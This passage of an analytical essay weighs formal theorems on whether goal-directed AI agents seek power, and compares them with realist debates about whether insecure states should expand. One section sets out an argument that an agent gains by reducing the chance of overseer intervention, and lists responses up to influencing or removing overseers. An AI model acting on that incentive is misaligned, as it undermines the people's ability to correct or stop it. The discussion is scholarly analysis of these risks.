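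This matters for Benson-Tilsen and Soares's reply to people who point to the abundance of resources in space. They argue that an agent mining the asteroid belt would still strip the Earth unless doing so used more resources than it yielded. They estimate that an average square metre of land receives about ten million joules of sunlight a day and has a hundred million stored in biomass. Their reply holds if the agent can always use more energy. If its core can be completed with a limited amount, plentiful energy elsewhere is a good reason to think it may never need the Earth's.

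The theorems therefore support the conclusion of unlimited expansion only for a core that can always benefit from more resources. Bostrom's planet would qualify if computers could keep finding better uses for it, or if each new defence made it slightly safer. The first possibility can be represented in the region model, but the second is very hard to represent there.

### No enemies and no surprises

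In the model, the core's next state depends only on its present state and on what the agent does there, so nothing in another region, such as an army or an asteroid, can affect it. A modeller could write a scheduled attack into the core's own rules, but conquering the region the attack supposedly came from wouldn't prevent it. The agent also chooses when to stop, and nothing after that moment affects its utility, so it has no reason to protect the core afterwards.

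In any region, the agent can lose only the resources it sent there. A neighbour who fights back can make entering that region a net loss, but cannot attack the core or the resources held in reserve. The model therefore leaves out the danger of provoking others, which did much to limit expansion in the earlier cost-benefit model. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that to include other agents, they must assume their agent can predict the results of its actions when others are present. They do infer that it would trade with humans as long as trade yielded more than force.

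The model also leaves out uncertainty. Each action has one result, and the agent always finds the best plan, so it has no reason to check its work or insure against accidents. Benson-Tilsen and Soares concede that this makes the agent more or less omniscient, and that their model is not suited to predicting when a more limited agent would start behaving this way. They also place the agent outside the universe it acts on, which makes its own survival awkward to represent.

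The theorems support the part of Bostrom's argument about gathering material to improve the home planet. They show why an indifferent agent takes useful resources, but they do not model defence.

### Power as a range of possible outcomes

Tarsney objects that we can learn little about agents in general from a theorem built on special rules for regions and resources. He starts instead from a decision tree, a diagram of choices and chance events that ends in final outcomes. At any point in the tree, the agent can bring about certain *lotteries*, which assign a probability to each outcome. It has more power at one point than at another if it can choose from a wider range of lotteries there.

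Tarsney then considers a "random agent", whose goals are unknown except that it prefers some outcomes to others. Each outcome is equally likely to be its favourite. Power is a convergent goal in the strict sense if a random agent is more likely to choose the more powerful position than the less powerful one, and in the absolute sense if it is practically certain to do so.

If one position offers every lottery that another does, plus some extra ones, a random agent is more likely to choose it. Convergence is then strict but not absolute, because the agent may have no use for the extra lotteries. If the range is wider in every direction, convergence is absolute, because the agent can improve on its best lottery from the narrower position by shifting a little probability from an outcome it likes less to one it likes more.

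Real choices are rarely so one-sided. Annexing a province may rule out an alliance, so each option opens some possibilities and closes others. Tarsney's proof that power cannot rank all options uses a choice of this kind. With four possible outcomes, it works as follows:

| What the position allows | If one outcome is bad and three are good | If one outcome is good and three are bad |
|---|---|---|
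| Rule out any one outcome, leaving the others equally likely | Certain of a good outcome | 1/3 chance of the good outcome |
| Raise any one outcome to a probability of 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each | 5/6 chance of a good outcome | 1/2 chance of the good outcome |

An agent that only wants to avoid one outcome chooses the first position, while an agent that only wants to achieve one outcome chooses the second. We can't say which position a random agent would probably prefer without knowing which kind of agent is more common.

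Knowing the agent's core removes this difficulty. If a guardian cares only about whether its core survives, the value of any position is the highest chance of survival it offers. Every position can then be ranked, but the most powerful one may not come first. Suppose a treaty that restricts what the guardian may do raises the core's chance of survival to 98 per cent, while a conquest that opens up many new possibilities raises it to 97 per cent. The guardian signs the treaty, although someone who knew nothing about its goal might have guessed that it would choose the conquest.

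Absolute power avoids the problem of comparison. An agent that can bring about any outcome with certainty can both avoid what it fears and get what it wants, so no agent could be in a better position, whatever its goal. Nearly absolute power is nearly as good, because small changes in the available lotteries make only small differences to expected utility. Tarsney's result therefore predicts more about agents within reach of such power, unless their prospects are already very good without it.

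### Desires drawn at random

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, also asks what an agent with random desires would do, but lets the agent care about how it reaches an outcome as well as the outcome itself. An agent that wants to calculate the digits of pi might prefer not to stop calculating in order to dismantle humanity for parts. Given any two acts, an agent with random desires is equally likely to prefer either.

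With three or more acts, an agent with random desires is more likely to choose some than others. If an act leads to one outcome for certain, its expected utility is the value of that outcome, which may be very high or very low. If an act could lead to several outcomes, its expected utility is the average of their values, weighted by probability, which is usually less extreme. If all the values come from the same bell curve, the expected utility of an even gamble between two outcomes varies only about 71 per cent as much as that of a certain outcome. The act whose expected utility varies most is the most likely to be the best, and also the most likely to be the worst. The agent is therefore more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance, though sometimes only slightly. In Gallow's illustration, three acts have about a 38, 33 and 29 per cent chance of being chosen.

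Gallow found two other tendencies in agents with random desires. In many decisions, such an agent tends to keep its present desires, because with different desires it might later choose something it doesn't want now. It also tends to choose acts that could lead to more choices later, since the best of many future options will probably be better than a single option available now.

But Gallow found no general tendency to seek survival or resources. In one game, for example, the agent can either stop and certainly live, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of dying. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. Because playing could lead to more choices, an agent with random desires is more likely to play than to stop.

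This doesn't rule out a tendency to gather resources in particular settings. Even if any two complete plans are equally likely to be best, the best one probably starts with gathering resources if most of the available plans do. Gallow accepts that seeking choices and seeking resources may overlap in some decisions. The remaining disagreement is about which decisions a powerful agent would face, which no theorem about random desires can settle.

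Gallow's results are compatible with those of Benson-Tilsen and Soares because the two papers describe different agents. Gallow's agents assign each possible outcome its own random value, so the chance that one is exactly indifferent to what happens in some region is zero. Benson-Tilsen and Soares assume that indifference. Gallow's results are therefore a reason to doubt that most possible agents would take whatever they could use, but no reason to doubt that a narrowly concerned agent would.

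### From a useful resource to a catastrophe

Thorstad's distinction between finding power useful, pursuing it and pursuing it to the point of catastrophe applies to these theorems too. In the region model, the agent pursues whatever is useful because getting it takes few resources and nothing else competes for its attention. In Gallow's contrasting example, becoming a billionaire would help with many goals but isn't worth the time it would take. Even when the agent acts, a "non-null action" may be as small as burning a single bit. The Bit Universe example reaches near-total destruction only by assuming that enough zeros remain elsewhere.

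Thorstad (2024) criticises the region model in an earlier paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show*. He finds it unsurprising that an agent which cares nothing for humans would treat humans badly, just as he grinds coffee beans every morning without concern for their welfare. He notes that the weights in the Bit Universe come from outside the model, presumably from the agent's designers. If they gave the human region a high weight, the agent would move resources into it. They could also reduce the utility of any act that humans would probably judge catastrophic.

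A high weight is less reassuring than this suggests, because the agent would fill the region with what it values there, which might not be what the residents want. Discounting catastrophic acts addresses the danger more directly, provided that the agent can estimate human judgements well. These are reasons to think that designers could avoid building an indifferent agent, but the theorem would still apply if they built one.

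Thorstad also criticizes a theorem that assumes much less about the agent's goal. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved it in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). In the simplest example, an agent can enter one of two rooms or shut down permanently. Each room contains several states the agent can move between, while shutdown is a single state. Turner and colleagues take any list of rewards for these states and consider the ways of rearranging them among the states. Entering a room is best under at least as many arrangements as shutting down is, because the rooms contain more states that could receive a high reward. From this they conjecture that agents that plan far ahead will tend to accumulate resources at others' expense.

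Thorstad replies that we can learn little about any actual agent by counting reassignments. Suppose he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. If those values were swapped, he would rob her. Adding blackmail and murder to his options creates many more reassignments that would make him a criminal, but it doesn't make him any more likely to become one.

He also proposes replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland has enough states, the same counting argument implies that most agents would choose to go there, which would make the danger easy to remove. If a sensible agent would instead see that Dreamland's states are all much alike, then counting states was not a good way to predict its behaviour in the first place.

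The objection is even stronger for a guardian, because anyone who knows its core already knows which outcomes it values. It would accept shutdown if its core would be equally safe without it, and otherwise it would have a reason to resist, regardless of the number of states on either side.

### A direction without a size

In *The Veto Variable* (August 2026), Clark considers an agent whose goal takes time and whose overseers can stop it or change its goal. Let *X* be how much the agent expects to achieve if nobody intervenes, *v* the probability that somebody does, and *L* the expected loss if so. The agent expects to achieve *X* − *vL*. If *L* is positive, the agent expects to achieve more when *v* is lower, whatever its goal is. The derivation doesn't depend on counting goals or drawing them at random, so Gallow's criticism doesn't affect it. It does require that the agent sees no benefit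 in being corrected, since an agent that expected its overseers to catch its mistakes might prefer a higher *v*.

The same formula can describe defence. If *v* is the probability that an outsider attacks the core and *L* is the expected damage, a guardian has a reason to make an attack less likely. The region model cannot represent this kind of threat.

But the formula gives only the direction of the incentive. Clark concedes that hardware failures and rival agents reduce an agent's prospects in the same way, and that *vL* may be negligible. If the chance of intervention is one in a thousand and intervention would destroy half the value of the goal, eliminating the danger is worth only 0.05 per cent of that value. Clark writes that a well-behaved agent that people have little reason to stop still has the incentive, but that its strength is negligible.

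Clark also tested whether AI models could work out the argument themselves, giving eight models from different developers the premises in neutral language, ten times each. In 60 of the 79 answers received, the model concluded that the agent had a reason to make intervention less likely or less harmful. The reasoning is evidently easy to reproduce, though Clark stresses that the test is not evidence of what any AI system wants.

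An agent can also have a reason to lower *v* without having a reason to seize control. Clark lists four possible responses to oversight: complying with it, becoming indispensable, influencing the overseers and removing them. The agent's choice depends on how well each would work and what its drawbacks would be. A guardian with dangerous neighbours can similarly reassure them, make itself useful to them or try to subdue them, and any of these might make an attack less likely.

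## Realist theory: whether insecure states should expand

Realism is the closest existing theory of agents that want to survive and have no protector, and realists have argued for decades about whether such agents should expand.

Hans Morgenthau, who brought realism into the academic study of international relations in the 1940s, thought that people have a natural urge to dominate one another. This makes power close to a final goal. In 1979, Kenneth Waltz instead explained states' competition for power by anarchy, the absence of any authority above them. Even states that want only safety compete, because each has to protect itself. Power is then an instrumental goal, as it is for Bostrom's home-planet agent. Scholars call such theories structural realism because they explain what states do by their situation rather than their character.

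Structural realists disagree about whether insecure states should expand. Offensive realists think anarchy gives strong states a reason to expand whenever the drawbacks are acceptable, while defensive realists think it more often gives them a reason not to.

### Mearsheimer's argument

John Mearsheimer set out offensive realism in *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001). Glenn Snyder (2002), in *Mearsheimer's World*, a long review of the book, lists its five premises:

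1. No authority stands above states.
2. Great powers have some ability to attack one another.
3. No state can be certain what the others intend.
4. Survival is each great power's primary goal.
5. Great powers act rationally.

Mearsheimer infers that a state in this position is safest when it is much stronger than everyone near it. Great powers therefore look for chances to gain power at their rivals' expense, and are satisfied only when they reach hegemony, meaning they are the only great power in the system. Dominating the whole world is practically impossible unless a state could devastate its rivals with nuclear weapons without fearing retaliation, so the realistic aim is to dominate one's own region and keep any other state from dominating a neighbouring one. Mearsheimer counts only one state that has dominated its region in modern times, the United States in the Western Hemisphere.

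In Mearsheimer's theory, states expand only when they expect the benefits to exceed the risks and costs, and a state that meets firm resistance waits for a better moment. But he does not think states can opt out of competition. In the magazine India's World, a summary of *The Iron Cage of International Anarchy* (2026), his work on great-power competition since 1800, quotes him as writing that "States in anarchy have no choice but to compete".

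For Mearsheimer, a state survives only if it keeps both its territory and its political independence. Slenzok (2025), in *What is Wrong with Mearsheimer's Offensive Realism?*, borrows a comparison with business from the political scientist James Fearon. A firm may willingly merge with a larger one, and the people of North Korea might be better off if the South annexed their country. A guardian that cared only about a planet's physical condition could likewise let somebody stronger look after it. A state can't do that if it also wants to protect its independence, which makes its core harder to protect than a planet.

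### What the inference adds to a wish to survive

Waltz and most other realists would accept nearly all of Mearsheimer's five premises, yet Waltz concluded that sensible states seek only an "appropriate" amount of power. Glenn Snyder attributes their disagreement to Mearsheimer's unstated assumption that great powers value security very highly and therefore seek as much of it as they can get, rather than just enough, as Waltz's states do.

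Even a state that wants as much security as possible needs further reasons to attack, one of which concerns its rivals' intentions. Being unsure of a neighbour's intentions doesn't require assuming the worst, though Mearsheimer wrote that states worried about survival "must make worst-case assumptions about their rivals' intentions". Slenzok observes that Canadians know, though not with certainty, that the United States will not overrun them any time soon. Mearsheimer also expects rational states to consider one another's preferences, which would be pointless if states could learn nothing about those preferences.

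Mearsheimer's argument about the future is stronger. A friendly government may fall, and a margin of strength adequate today may be too small in thirty years, so a state that could dominate its region now would be unwise to pass up the chance. Slenzok doubts that politicians facing re-election think so far ahead. An agent that had to guard its core indefinitely would think that far ahead, but it would also have to count what it could gain from decades of cooperation. Slenzok cites another critic, Shiping Tang, who complains that Mearsheimer's states look far ahead when they prepare for conflict but only a short way ahead when they consider cooperating.

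Mearsheimer's argument also requires that attacking can make a state safer. His premise that great powers can hurt one another doesn't establish this. Two countries whose nuclear forces would survive a first strike can hurt each other, but neither becomes safer by trying. Mearsheimer argues from historical data that conquest often succeeds and often benefits the conqueror.

Bids for regional dominance have a poor record, however. Slenzok takes five from Mearsheimer's book, and four of them failed: those by Napoleonic France, Germany under Wilhelm II, Germany under Hitler, and Japan in the 1930s and 1940s. The fifth, by the United States, succeeded against exceptionally weak competitors. Slenzok concludes that Mearsheimer confuses the value of having hegemony with the value of trying to get it.

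Suppose that hegemony brings perfect safety, a failed bid destroys the state, and one bid in five succeeds. A bid then makes sense only for a state with less than a 20 per cent chance of surviving without one. If a failed bidder keeps half of what it values, the threshold rises to 60 per cent, but a state below that is still in serious trouble. Five cases are too few to establish the real odds. Mearsheimer replies that the losers took calculated risks and came close to winning, but coming close does little for an agent whose only aim is to keep what it has.

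Finally, further expansion must keep adding enough security to be worthwhile. Glenn Snyder suggests defining security roughly as the probability that nobody will violate a state's core interests over some reasonable period. As in the earlier cost-benefit model, additional security eventually stops being worth pursuing. Defensive realists expect states to reach that point well before hegemony. Mearsheimer expects strong states to become more aggressive as their advantage grows, which suggests that each gain makes the next one easier or more valuable.

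Slenzok adds that governments also want schools, transport and prosperity, so a fairly safe state will spend additional money on those instead of on arms. This is a good objection to Mearsheimer's account of actual governments, but it barely applies to an agent that cares only about protecting one domain, because that agent has no other goals to spend money on. To show that such an agent should stop expanding, one has to show that further expansion would make that domain less safe.

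### Why defensive realists advise restraint

Waltz thought that a state's first concern is to keep its position in the system, and that a state that accumulates excessive power usually drives others to combine against it. Defensive realists add that conquest is often a burden even when no outside state intervenes. The conqueror has to garrison a hostile population, repair what the war destroyed and defend a longer border, and nationalism makes people harder to rule from abroad.

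New territory can also create new dangers at its edge. Jack Snyder's *Imperial Temptations* (2003) gives the example of the British conquest of what is now Pakistan, which moved the empire's turbulent frontier to Afghanistan. An agent that valued its outposts only for their usefulness could abandon one that became a liability. Empires find this hard, partly because they come to protect outposts for their own sake.

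Expansion can still benefit a state. Taliaferro (2000), in *Security Seeking under Anarchy*, describes defensive realism as the view that the international system rewards expansion only under certain conditions. He says states' responses to that system depend on the security dilemma, conditions such as the offence-defence balance, material power and domestic politics. Robert Jervis, in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, had already analysed when states can defend themselves without threatening others. Taliaferro thinks moderate policies are generally the best way to become secure, and that leaders often expand because they wrongly believe only aggression will make their states safe.

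Charles Glaser went further, arguing in a 1994 article that cooperation can itself be a way for a state to protect itself. A state that wants only safety can show this through its choice of weapons. Fortifications are little use for invasion, so a government that builds them instead of tanks gives up a capability an aggressor would want, and that sacrifice makes the signal believable.

Sending this signal is also dangerous. *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma* argues that a state often has to make itself more vulnerable to potential aggressors to demonstrate its motives. A country that scraps its tanks to reassure a peaceful neighbour also becomes a more tempting target for a greedy one. The signal also reveals more about present intentions than future ones, unless the state gives up something that would take years to rebuild. Such restraint suits an agent that is already fairly safe, or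 one that can reassure others in small steps and watch how they respond.

Mearsheimer objected in the journal *Security Studies* that Glaser's theory is normative, meaning that it describes what states ought to do and doesn't explain what they have done. If so, it may be a poor guide to European history. It could still be right about whether a rational agent that wants only safety has good reason to expand, because that question is also normative.

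### What neighbours do when a state grows

Much of the dispute is about how other states will react to expansion. Waltz expects them to balance by arming or forming alliances to hold the growing state in check, so early conquests would unite the neighbours against the conqueror. Mearsheimer expects a good deal of *buck-passing*, in which each threatened state holds back and hopes that another will do the fighting. A determined state may then be able to defeat them one at a time.

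Buck-passing, or leaving another state to fight an aggressor, is tempting because the state that fights bears most of the losses. A long war may also weaken both sides, leaving the bystander relatively stronger. But if the state doing the fighting collapses, the bystander faces the aggressor alone, as the Soviet Union did after Germany defeated France in 1940.

Mearsheimer concluded from five historical cases of aggression that threatened great powers generally prefer to pass the buck, leaving another state to resist the aggressor. For example, France and Austria each wrongly thought the other could handle Prussia, which beat Austria in 1866 and France in 1870. Glenn Snyder accepts this example but disputes counting Britain and Russia as buck-passers in the same wars. He argues that they were balancing, because they stood aside in order to let a stronger Prussia offset their other rivals.

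Even Mearsheimer expects states to balance against a rising power, rather than leave that to others, when it is strong enough to dominate the region and shares a land border with them. France and Russia allied before the First World War because both were exposed to Germany and neither could match it alone. Coalitions thus tend to form late, once a state has grown enough to alarm everyone and has the most to lose.

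The two camps agree that great powers rarely *bandwagon*, or join the stronger side. Waltz took this as evidence that states do not want as much power as possible. If they did, he argued, they would join the winner, and a world hegemony would result. Mearsheimer replies that the junior partner would get the smaller share of the spoils. Glenn Snyder finds Waltz's explanation more plausible, because a state whose help decides a war might bargain for a large share.

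Neighbours also have to guess why a state is growing. An arms build-up may be defensive, but taking territory already harms somebody, so others reasonably expect the state to take more. Snyder remarks that a state seeking security this way may behave almost exactly like one that wants to be bigger. A guardian that annexes a province for protection therefore can't count on its good intentions to reassure its neighbours.

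Waltz and Mearsheimer disagree about the danger that each acquisition provokes, which is *m* in the earlier cost-benefit model. Waltz thinks this danger is high and rises as the state grows. Mearsheimer thinks it often stays low for a while, and that it falls sharply for the rare state that becomes strong enough to make resistance hopeless.

### Who gains from the belief in expansion

Jack Snyder's *Myths of Empire* (1991) compares Germany, Japan, Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States to explain why, if expansion so often backfires, so many governments have believed in it. The "myths" are beliefs that exaggerate how well military expansion can secure a state.

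Some of the people who spread these beliefs profit from them, while taxpayers and conscripts bear most of the losses. The directors of the Krupp steelworks, for instance, subsidised the belligerent German Navy League before 1914. Groups with different expansionist aims can also support each other's plans, so the state ends up with more enemies than any of them intended.

People with better information may be unable to correct the error. When a civilian planning board in imperial Japan pointed out contradictions in the militarists' plans, the government fired the board's experts. Leaders may also use foreign enemies to rally support at home. Later generations forget where the beliefs came from and hold them sincerely, which the political scientist Stephen Van Evera calls "blowback".

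A single agent with no factions to satisfy would lack these sources of error but could still make some of the same mistakes. *Imperial Temptations* lists eight myths. The last column of the table covers whether each could mislead a rational agent with no domestic politics.

| Belief | Example | Could it mislead a single agent? |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers have the advantage | Germany's plan for a quick victory over France in 1914 | Yes, if it has little experience of war |
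| Attack before a rival grows stronger | German leaders who wanted war with Russia before its army improved | Yes, because the rival may really be growing |
| The enemy is deadly if left alone but easy to crush | Japan's view of the United States before Pearl Harbor | Less easily, because the two halves tend to conflict |
| Others will join the stronger side | Soviet pressure on Berlin during the Cold War | Yes, if it misjudges other agents |
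| Threats win friends | Germany's attempt to split France from Britain over Morocco | Yes, for the same reason |
| One small loss will bring down everything | The British and French dispute over Fashoda, on the Upper Nile, in 1898 | Yes, especially if it fears even remote dangers |
| Conquest will bring riches or fulfil a mission | German hopes for Central Africa | It could overestimate the riches, but has no mission |
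| Every consideration favours attack | The American case for invading Iraq in 2002 | Less easily, because it has no audience to persuade |

The domino belief seems the most dangerous for a guardian. During the Fashoda crisis, British officials feared that France would dam the Nile, that the resulting chaos in Egypt would force Britain out of the Suez Canal, and that losing the canal would cut the route to India. Each step was conceivable, but the sequence was very unlikely. An agent that multiplied the probabilities correctly would see this, though it might act anyway if acting took almost no effort.

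The belief that a state should strike before a rival grows is harder to dismiss as a myth, because rivals do sometimes become more dangerous and a state that waits may face a worse war later. Jack Snyder objects that preventive action turns a possible enemy into a certain one and alarms other states. He quotes Bismarck's remark that preventive war is like committing suicide from fear of death. The objection is persuasive when the threat is hypothetical, but less so when a stronger attacker is sure to come.

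Snyder's choice of cases is also a problem. He uses "empire" for a powerful state that expands by force past the point at which the costs begin to rise sharply, so every empire has by definition gone too far. Its leaders' arguments will look like myths in retrospect, but the same arguments may have served other states that stopped in time. Snyder himself stresses that Prussia under Bismarck gained a great deal by war without provoking a coalition against it.

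Offensive realists do not endorse every war justified on security grounds. In 2002, Mearsheimer and 31 other scholars bought a newspaper advertisement opposing an invasion of Iraq.

### Why island powers expand

Island powers provide a test of whether insecurity drives expansion, because they are hard to invade. An army crossing the sea can land only a few soldiers at a time, and they are very vulnerable as they come ashore. Mearsheimer calls this "the stopping power of water" and uses it to explain why Britain never tried to conquer Europe and why the United States did not go on to conquer Europe or Asia. Defensive realists agree that an island is easier to defend, so if states expand because they feel unsafe, island powers should expand least.

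In *Revisiting Insularity and Expansion*, Schuessler, Shifrinson and Blagden point to three island powers that expanded enormously: Britain in the nineteenth century, Japan from the late nineteenth century and the United States after 1945. They count the United States as an island power because it is the only great power on its landmass. None of the three absorbed another great power, but Britain competed with France and Germany for colonies in Africa, and Japan fought Russia as it expanded in East Asia. The United States stationed large forces in Europe, Asia and the Middle East.

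The puzzle depends partly on what counts as expansion. Schuessler and colleagues argue that earlier scholars focused too narrowly on conquest. A great power can also expand by building a *sphere of influence*, an area in which it dominates other states' strategic affairs. It can do this by offering protection, giving aid, basing troops or applying pressure. Much of the American sphere grew through negotiation, and some historians call it an "empire by invitation".

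Because water protects it, an island power can spend less on defending its home and use more of its resources abroad, an advantage Schuessler and colleagues call "freedom to roam". Other states also fear it less than they fear a strong neighbour with a land border, so they are more willing to accept its protection and less inclined to unite against it. They are most likely to invite it in when a local power threatens to dominate their region or when rival great powers divide the region.

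The earlier model can produce the same pattern. Suppose a continental state faces a 10 per cent risk of losing its core, and each unit of outside holdings brings 0.011 in costs and provoked danger combined. It does best with about 2 units. An island state with only a 2 per cent risk, but a combined burden of 0.0005 per unit, does best with about 5. The numbers are invented, but they show how a safer state can expand more despite having a weaker motive.

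This undermines the simple rule that greater danger produces greater expansion, but it doesn't show that island powers expanded for safety. Schuessler and colleagues say that insularity can explain only a great power's opportunities to expand, not why it wants to, and they allow for motives other than security. Fareed Zakaria's study of American expansion similarly connects it with the growing strength of the US government. Even a defensive motive may concern something far from home. Britain took control of Egypt to secure the Suez Canal, which mattered largely because it led to India.

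The stopping power of water is disputed. Glenn Snyder notes that Japan successfully invaded the Asian mainland, which Mearsheimer attributes to the weakness of Russia and China. If so, Snyder suggests, strong opponents may be what stops expansion, or some states may not be interested in expanding. Christopher Layne, another realist, asks why an ocean that keeps the United States from dominating Europe would not also protect the United States from a state that did dominate Europe.

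### From assumptions to actual states

In realist theory, an agent that wants only to survive should expand if it has good reason to fear others, attack works, its gains make it safer, and its neighbours respond too late or too weakly. If its neighbours would respond in time and with enough force, it should usually not expand. *The Best Defense*, a review of Mearsheimer's book in The National Interest, similarly says that defensive realists expect states to stop well short of hegemony if geography, technology or social organisation favours the defence.

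Mearsheimer's case studies can't show how often those assumptions hold. He examined Japan, Germany, the Soviet Union, Italy, Britain and the United States. Glenn Snyder remarks that the first four were about as aggressive a group of states as one could imagine. Mearsheimer left out Austria, France, Prussia and Russia before 1917 for reasons of space, though he was confident that they would support his theory.

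It is also difficult to use a state's restraint as evidence against Mearsheimer. Germany fought no wars of expansion in Europe between 1871 and 1900, which he explains by saying that it would have lost one. That may be true, but Snyder warns that if every state that holds back is assumed to be waiting for a better opportunity, no evidence could refute the theory. Richard Rosecrance, in *War and Peace*, objects that states sometimes do not use capabilities they clearly have, for reasons that include ideology, democracy and economic ties. Determining whether a state was deterred or content would require cases in which a threatened state had a good opportunity to expand and its leaders left a record of why they declined.

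## The security dilemma and models of conflict between cautious agents

Two states that want only to be safe can still end up in an arms race or a war. Herz (1950) named this problem in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* and described it as a vicious circle. Groups with no authority above them fear that others will attack or dominate them, so they acquire power. This makes the others less secure, so they prepare for the worst. Since nobody ever feels entirely safe, the competition continues.

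The British historian Herbert Butterfield described much the same predicament at about the same time. Booth and Wheeler's *Rethinking the Security Dilemma* (2008) contrasts the two accounts. Herz attributed the predicament to the way groups live side by side, where each must be ready to kill or perish. Butterfield attributed it to a failure of imagination. Because people know that they mean no harm, they cannot see why anyone would fear them. Agents that understood one another very well could escape the problem on Butterfield's account, but on Herz's, understanding would help only if it also changed what they could safely do.

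Booth and Wheeler add that leaders have to interpret what a neighbour is doing and then choose how to respond. Weapons are poor evidence of motives, because even a shield is useful to someone attacking with a sword. Leaders may create the hostility they feared if they arm against a harmless neighbour, or lose a war if they trust a dangerous one.

### Reaching outward and frightening others

Jervis distinguished two problems, one of which is that states seek control beyond their borders to protect what they already have. A country that cannot supply itself in wartime wants control over its suppliers. A country that fears invasion wants a buffer, which is neutral or controlled territory that keeps a rival at a distance. Crossing it takes an attacker time and leaves fewer soldiers for the final assault. A government that fears revolution may even want a say in its neighbours' domestic politics.

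Expansion for the sake of security can go on for a long time, even without greed, because each acquisition needs protection too. The British statesman Arthur Balfour complained that the gateways of India kept getting further away from India. A large state also finds it harder to retreat, because others take a great power's withdrawal from an exposed position as a sign of weakness, though they may see nothing unusual in a small state doing the same.

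The other problem is the security dilemma. Some defences, such as bars on a house's windows, don't threaten others, but a navy strong enough to keep a country's shipping lanes open can also blockade its neighbours.

The incentive to expand and the security dilemma can each occur without the other. Bostrom's home-planet agent has a reason to expand even though its universe contains no one else to frighten. Two states that build missiles at home frighten each other without taking any land. The problems are worst together, because a state that seizes a buffer zone alarms everyone with an interest in that territory and may leave another state's border exposed.

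A state's dependence on suppliers and its neighbours' fear of its weapons have different remedies. If some authority could guarantee the state's supplies, it would no longer need to control its suppliers, but the guarantee would do little to calm neighbours who feared its navy. Switching to weapons that are useless for attack would calm the neighbours but would not supply the state with food in wartime.

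### How much trust cooperation needs

Jervis used Jean-Jacques Rousseau's story of a stag hunt to show how agents who all prefer the same outcome can fail to reach it. If all the hunters stay at their posts, they catch a stag and eat well. If one leaves to chase a rabbit, that hunter gets a small meal and the others get nothing. Each hunter therefore has reason to stay only if the others probably will.

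When the stag hunt is applied to two states, staying at one's post means disarming and chasing the rabbit means arming. Jervis only ranked the four outcomes, but treating the ranks as payoffs, with 4 as the best, gives a simple way to calculate how much trust is necessary.

| | The other state disarms | The other state arms |
|---|---|---|
| Disarm | 4 | 1 |
| Arm | 3 | 2 |

If the other state disarms with probability *p*, disarming yields 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) on average, and arming yields 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*). Disarming is better if *p* is above 1/2.

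Now suppose that the state becomes harder to conquer, so that disarming alone yields 1.8 instead of 1. Disarming is then the better choice whenever *p* is above 1/6. The neighbour is no more trustworthy than before, but the state needs less trust to disarm because it loses less if it is wrong about the neighbour.

Jervis thought that the fear of exploitation drives the security dilemma more than anything else. At the first ambiguous sign of danger, a resilient state can wait to see what the other side does and still survive. He contrasted Britain, which could take a relaxed view of disturbances on the Continent after 1815, with Austria, which could not.

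A guardian with one fragile core is in a far worse position than Britain was. If being exploited would mean losing the core, an outcome worth −8, the guardian should disarm only if it is more than 91 per cent sure that its neighbour will disarm too. It may therefore be very suspicious of its neighbour even if it wants nothing the neighbour owns.

But the size of the disaster alone doesn't determine whether to arm, because arming may not prevent it. If mutual armament is likely to end in a war that destroys the core, and so is worth −7, the necessary level of trust falls back to 1/2. A cautious agent has reason to arm only to the extent that being armed would be safer than being exploited.

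Resilience can also alarm others. A state that is hard to hurt because it is much stronger than everyone else can exploit them with little risk to itself. Jervis preferred a situation in which a state would lose little if others cheated but a great deal if cooperation collapsed, because it would then have no need to panic and would not want to start a fight.

States have other ways to reduce what they stand to lose. They can divide a large agreement into a series of small ones, so that no single betrayal does much damage and each side can check the other's conduct before continuing. Inspections give warning of betrayal, although they can't show what a future government will want.

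Some conflicts are prisoner's dilemmas, in which trust alone is not enough to make disarming worthwhile. If arming against a disarmed neighbour were worth 5 instead of 3, the state would do better to arm whatever the neighbour did, so no value of *p* would justify disarming in a single encounter. Repeated encounters can change that, because a state that exploits its neighbour may lose the benefits of later cooperation.

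Mistakes can keep a conflict going even when both sides would rather stop. *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2025), a survey of formal models, distinguishes public misperceptions, which eventually give way to cooperation, from private ones, which can trap the parties in conflict. When memory is limited, conflict recurs in cycles.

### Four situations

How badly one state's defences threaten another depends on the offence-defence balance, which is how easy it is to attack and conquer compared with defending. It also depends on whether other states can tell a defensive posture from an offensive one.

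The balance between offence and defence affects whether an arms race ends. Suppose a state adds 100 tanks and its neighbour needs only half as much new equipment to restore its safety. If the state responds in the same proportion, the additions run 100, 50, 25 and so on, and never total more than 200. If each addition requires a response 20 per cent larger, the additions run 100, 120, 144 and keep growing.

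The balance also affects whether a state should strike first. If the attacker has the advantage, a state that expects war has a reason to start it, and its neighbour knows this. Jervis compared a state in this position to a police officer in a dark alley facing a suspect who seems to be holding a weapon. If the defender has the advantage, a frightened state does better to man its fortifications and wait.

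Combining the two conditions gives the four situations below. The examples are nuclear ones that Jervis worked out during the Cold War.

| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Others cannot tell defence from offence** | Doubly dangerous. States that want only safety behave like aggressors. Example: each side has missiles that the other could destroy in a first strike. | The security dilemma remains, but both sides can be fairly safe. Example: each side has missiles that would mostly survive an attack. |
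| **Others can tell defence from offence** | There is no security dilemma, but aggression may succeed. Peaceful states can arm differently from aggressors and get some warning. Example: each side keeps its missiles on submarines that the other could find and sink. | Doubly safe. Peaceful states have no reason to buy offensive weapons. Example: each side keeps its missiles on submarines that the other cannot find. |

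A security seeker has the best reason to expand in the doubly dangerous situation, where offence has the advantage and looks much like defence. Attacking is then the surest way to keep what it has, so it acts like an aggressor even if it only wants to be left alone. If others can recognise defensive weapons but offence has a very large advantage, it may still attack before somebody else does. Jervis thought that in most periods of history, defence had the advantage but looked much like offence. If so, most security seekers have had reason to arm but less reason to conquer.

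Jervis treated nuclear weapons as equivalent to an advantage for defence as long as both sides could retaliate after an attack, even though neither could stop the other's missiles. Both sides can then be safe at once, without either taking any territory.

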